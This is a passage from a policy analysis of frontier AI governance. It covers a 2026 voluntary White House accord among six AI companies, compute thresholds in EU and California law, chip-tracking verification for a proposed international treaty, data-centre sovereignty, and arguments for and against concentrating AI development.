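The broadest agreement among American developers so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They include all five leading American developers and their main supplier of chips. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of control:

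1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any hacking the developer didn't intend;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

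The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord does not limit the size or speed of training and has no penalties. President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no timetable at first, but the companies agreed to one on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor of its own choosing and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. None of these deadlines has passed, so nobody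 can yet tell whether the audits will be strict.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but neither is among its six signatories (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Oracle did not sign either, so the accord does not include three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. It also does not include any Chinese developers or newer American laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

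A cost shock could change the accord's coverage by moving compute between companies. When SpaceXAI rented its Memphis site to Anthropic, the compute passed from one signatory to another. If a struggling signatory sold its chips to a start-up or a Chinese-owned cloud company, the accord would no longer cover that compute. Concentration among the signatories would keep coverage high, and a shock that favoured newcomers or foreign developers would lower it.

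Five direct competitors agreed on one text, although the laboratory results suggest that five is too many to cooperate. The accord required little of them, since none had to slow down or give up customers. Larger groups of governments have also reached agreements that require little. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi calling for trustworthy AI, but it included no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams. No group of developers or governments has yet signed an agreement that requires a member to slow down, and only such an agreement would test whether small numbers help.

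### Thresholds in the law

Regulators can't measure how dangerous a model is before it is trained, so several governments have used the amount of computation in training as a first filter. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 made companies report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, the speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

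A price rise can push a training run below a compute threshold. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed needs about 70 million hours to do 10²⁶ operations. At the rents SemiAnalysis found for one-year contracts, those hours cost about $119 million in October 2025 and $165 million in March 2026. A developer with $140 million to spend could have trained a model with 1.17 × 10²⁶ operations in October, which is above California's threshold, but only 0.85 × 10²⁶ in March, which is below it.

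The smaller model would not stay weaker than the October one for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the developer could match the October model within four months while staying under the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, is a real example. Scher and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold. Scarce chips gave DeepSeek one more reason to train efficiently, and an efficient model is more likely to fall outside a rule based on compute.

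A rise in hardware prices only slightly reduces the total number of models above a compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above various thresholds by projecting the world's training compute and dividing it among models of different sizes. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. They expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute, and a similar number in each factor of ten below that. By a rough calculation from those figures, a 25 per cent price rise with unchanged budgets would mean one or two fewer new models a year above a fixed threshold, and a doubling of prices would mean four or five fewer.

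Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supports the view that hardware prices matter less than investors' willingness to pay. Its median forecast is 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with $200 billion of hardware in the largest cluster. In a conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion because of disappointing AI progress, not expensive hardware. Only three models a year then come near the frontier, and the count falls to 61. Varying the price and efficiency of hardware over their plausible ranges changed the forecast much less than varying investment.

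Regulators can instead set a threshold relative to the largest run, such as a tenth of its size. A shock that changes every run by the same proportion leaves the number of models covered unchanged, so that number depends on how unequal the runs are. In Kumar and Manning's model, about 14 models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run if that run takes a sixth of all training compute, and about five do if it takes half. A shock that let the leader outspend everyone else would therefore exempt many developers from a relative rule without making their models less capable.

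Kumar and Manning assumed that more developers would train at the largest scale, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. But Microsoft had already hired away Inflection's founders in 2024, and Mistral is not among the largest users of compute, so a relative threshold may cover fewer companies than they expected.

Regulators also need developers to report their compute, because outsiders can't measure it well. In mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that it thought had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might have. When developers published too little information, it inferred a model's compute from its test scores. Those estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to hide any effect of a 25 per cent price rise.

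Data centre owners could report in place of developers. Five hyperscalers hold about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, so reports from those five could cover most of it. A cost shock that moved more chips to the hyperscalers would make this reporting easier even if the number of developers stayed the same. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but they can't always tell whether the customer is training a model or serving one.

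### Checking an international agreement

Governments that limited training would want proof that their rivals were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into finding the chips and then showing that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors would find the chips by tracking each one from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. They could start at once by visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, a chip could prove its own location by how quickly it answers signals from known places, but only if nobody can extract the secret key it uses to sign its answers.

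To let inspectors check how its chips are used, a data centre could keep a log of their work, and inspectors could rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the log accounted for nearly every chip-hour, too few hours would be left to hide a large training run. Another method limits how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join other groups to train a model. Scher and Thiergart note that most of these methods need years of development.

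Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a full treaty based on these ideas. They believe that superintelligent AI built with present methods could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and gather chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside those facilities. The low limit makes sense given the thresholds, because 16 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴.

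Concentration helps such a treaty. Scher and Thiergart argue that centralising compute, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments that have to take part. Scher and colleagues add that tracking is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Dispersion makes tracking harder because the government of each new host country must also admit inspectors. Developers can also link distant sites. A site with 5,000 H100s would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but 20 such sites would take about a month if linking them did not slow the work. Inspectors would then have to watch sites that look harmless on their own.

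A drawback of high prices is that they make smuggling more profitable. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 to form about 41,000 groups of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate existing chips as well as track new ones, since the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for the treaty than prices. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the cluster size that inspectors must watch falls just as fast, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to reach that capability. The treaty would therefore also ban some research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

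### Scattered sites and scattered control

When a shock pushes training abroad, the new host country gains legal power over the site, but the company's home country may keep some too. International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do elsewhere. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data to the government even when they store it abroad.

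*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States, together worth $360 billion. The table shows who operates them.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
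| Other foreign company | 12% | 1% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run a minority of the projects but most of the large ones. They account for about three-quarters of the investment with a known operator. Among projects described as being for AI, they operate 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value.

These numbers are uncertain because many projects have no identified operator. American companies' share of investment could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if they operate none of those projects, to 84 per cent, if they operate all of them. The researchers found projects with an AI search tool and checked each one by hand. They probably missed many in China, which publishes little about its projects. Their data also ends in 2024, before the largest AI projects in the Gulf.

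The effect of geographic dispersion on American control depends largely on which companies operate the computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's capacity is inside the United States. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the rest, the American government has some legal authority over about 76 per cent of the world's capacity, although gaps in the Chinese data make that figure too high. A server tariff that moved a tenth of the world's capacity abroad would leave that share unchanged if American companies operated all of the relocated capacity, and would reduce it by 10 percentage points if foreign companies did.

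Stargate UAE shows how the claims can overlap. The Emirati company G42 is building the site, but OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it. Washington could order the two American companies to keep records or stop a training run, while the Emirates control the land, the power supply and access to the site. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Hosting a data centre run by a foreign company likewise doesn't give a country full control over its own compute.

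### The case against concentration

So far, fewer companies and fewer sites have mostly seemed to help oversight. Critics of concentration worry about what those companies, or the governments that oversee them, could do with their power. Scher and colleagues strongly favour gathering chips under supervision, but they share part of this worry. They warn that on the present path a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, so that one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A cost shock that removed developers would make this outcome more likely by leaving fewer rivals to catch up or object.

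Governments may be no safer, because a treaty that tracks chips, monitors training runs and watches researchers would give them tools for repression. Scher and colleagues reply that these tools are less dangerous than superintelligence in a few private hands, and that governments can limit them with narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and public reporting. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. The limits on these tools work best where courts and legislatures are strong, which nobody can promise for every country in the coalition. A coalition led by two governments also has few outsiders able to correct it.

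Regulators may also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and national security reports that in May 2026 the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. A government that relies on a company's models for defence has a reason not to shut those models down. Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord, which is meant to restrain his company, and circulated the first draft.

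The government's own review of new models is also voluntary. An order signed in June 2026 lets developers give security agencies early access to their models but gives the agencies no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the administration to publish its review framework so that Congress could use it in writing the law.

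Regulators may hesitate to punish a firm when only a few like it remain. In 2002, a criminal indictment destroyed the auditor Arthur Andersen, leaving four large accounting firms. Three years later, KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and the Justice Department deferred prosecution. Many observers attributed this to fear of leaving only three firms. If there were only two or three frontier AI developers, each would be even harder to punish, especially if hospitals, banks and the army all relied on its models.

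Defenders of concentration answer that a regulator can know three companies better than thirty, needs fewer inspectors to oversee them, and can ask more of companies that can afford large safety teams. Having many developers also doesn't guarantee that they are independent. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent compute from companies that sell competing models, so there are fewer independent centres of power than laboratories. But knowing three companies well is of little use to a regulator without the legal power to stop them.

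Critics also worry about a single point of failure. Suppose each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of letting thieves copy its best model. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 23 per cent with five developers and 10 per cent with two. Suppose each also has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of a long breakdown. The chance that all of them break down in the same year is 1 in 400 with two developers and about 1 in 3 million with five. Having fewer developers is therefore safer if the main danger is a mistake by any one of them, but not if it is losing the service altogether.

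The risks to different developers aren't really independent, which weakens the case for relying on having several of them. The five American developers buy chips from the same few factories and rent from the same few clouds. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates also showed that an enemy can hit several sites at once. Facilities monitored under a treaty would also be vulnerable to attack, since a few large sites are easier to guard but also easier to target.

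Chips can be concentrated in one place without concentrating control over them. Ten companies could own the hardware at one monitored site, with inspectors from several countries and no single owner able to run a forbidden job. Conversely, five companies in five countries could all depend on one supplier that could cut them off.
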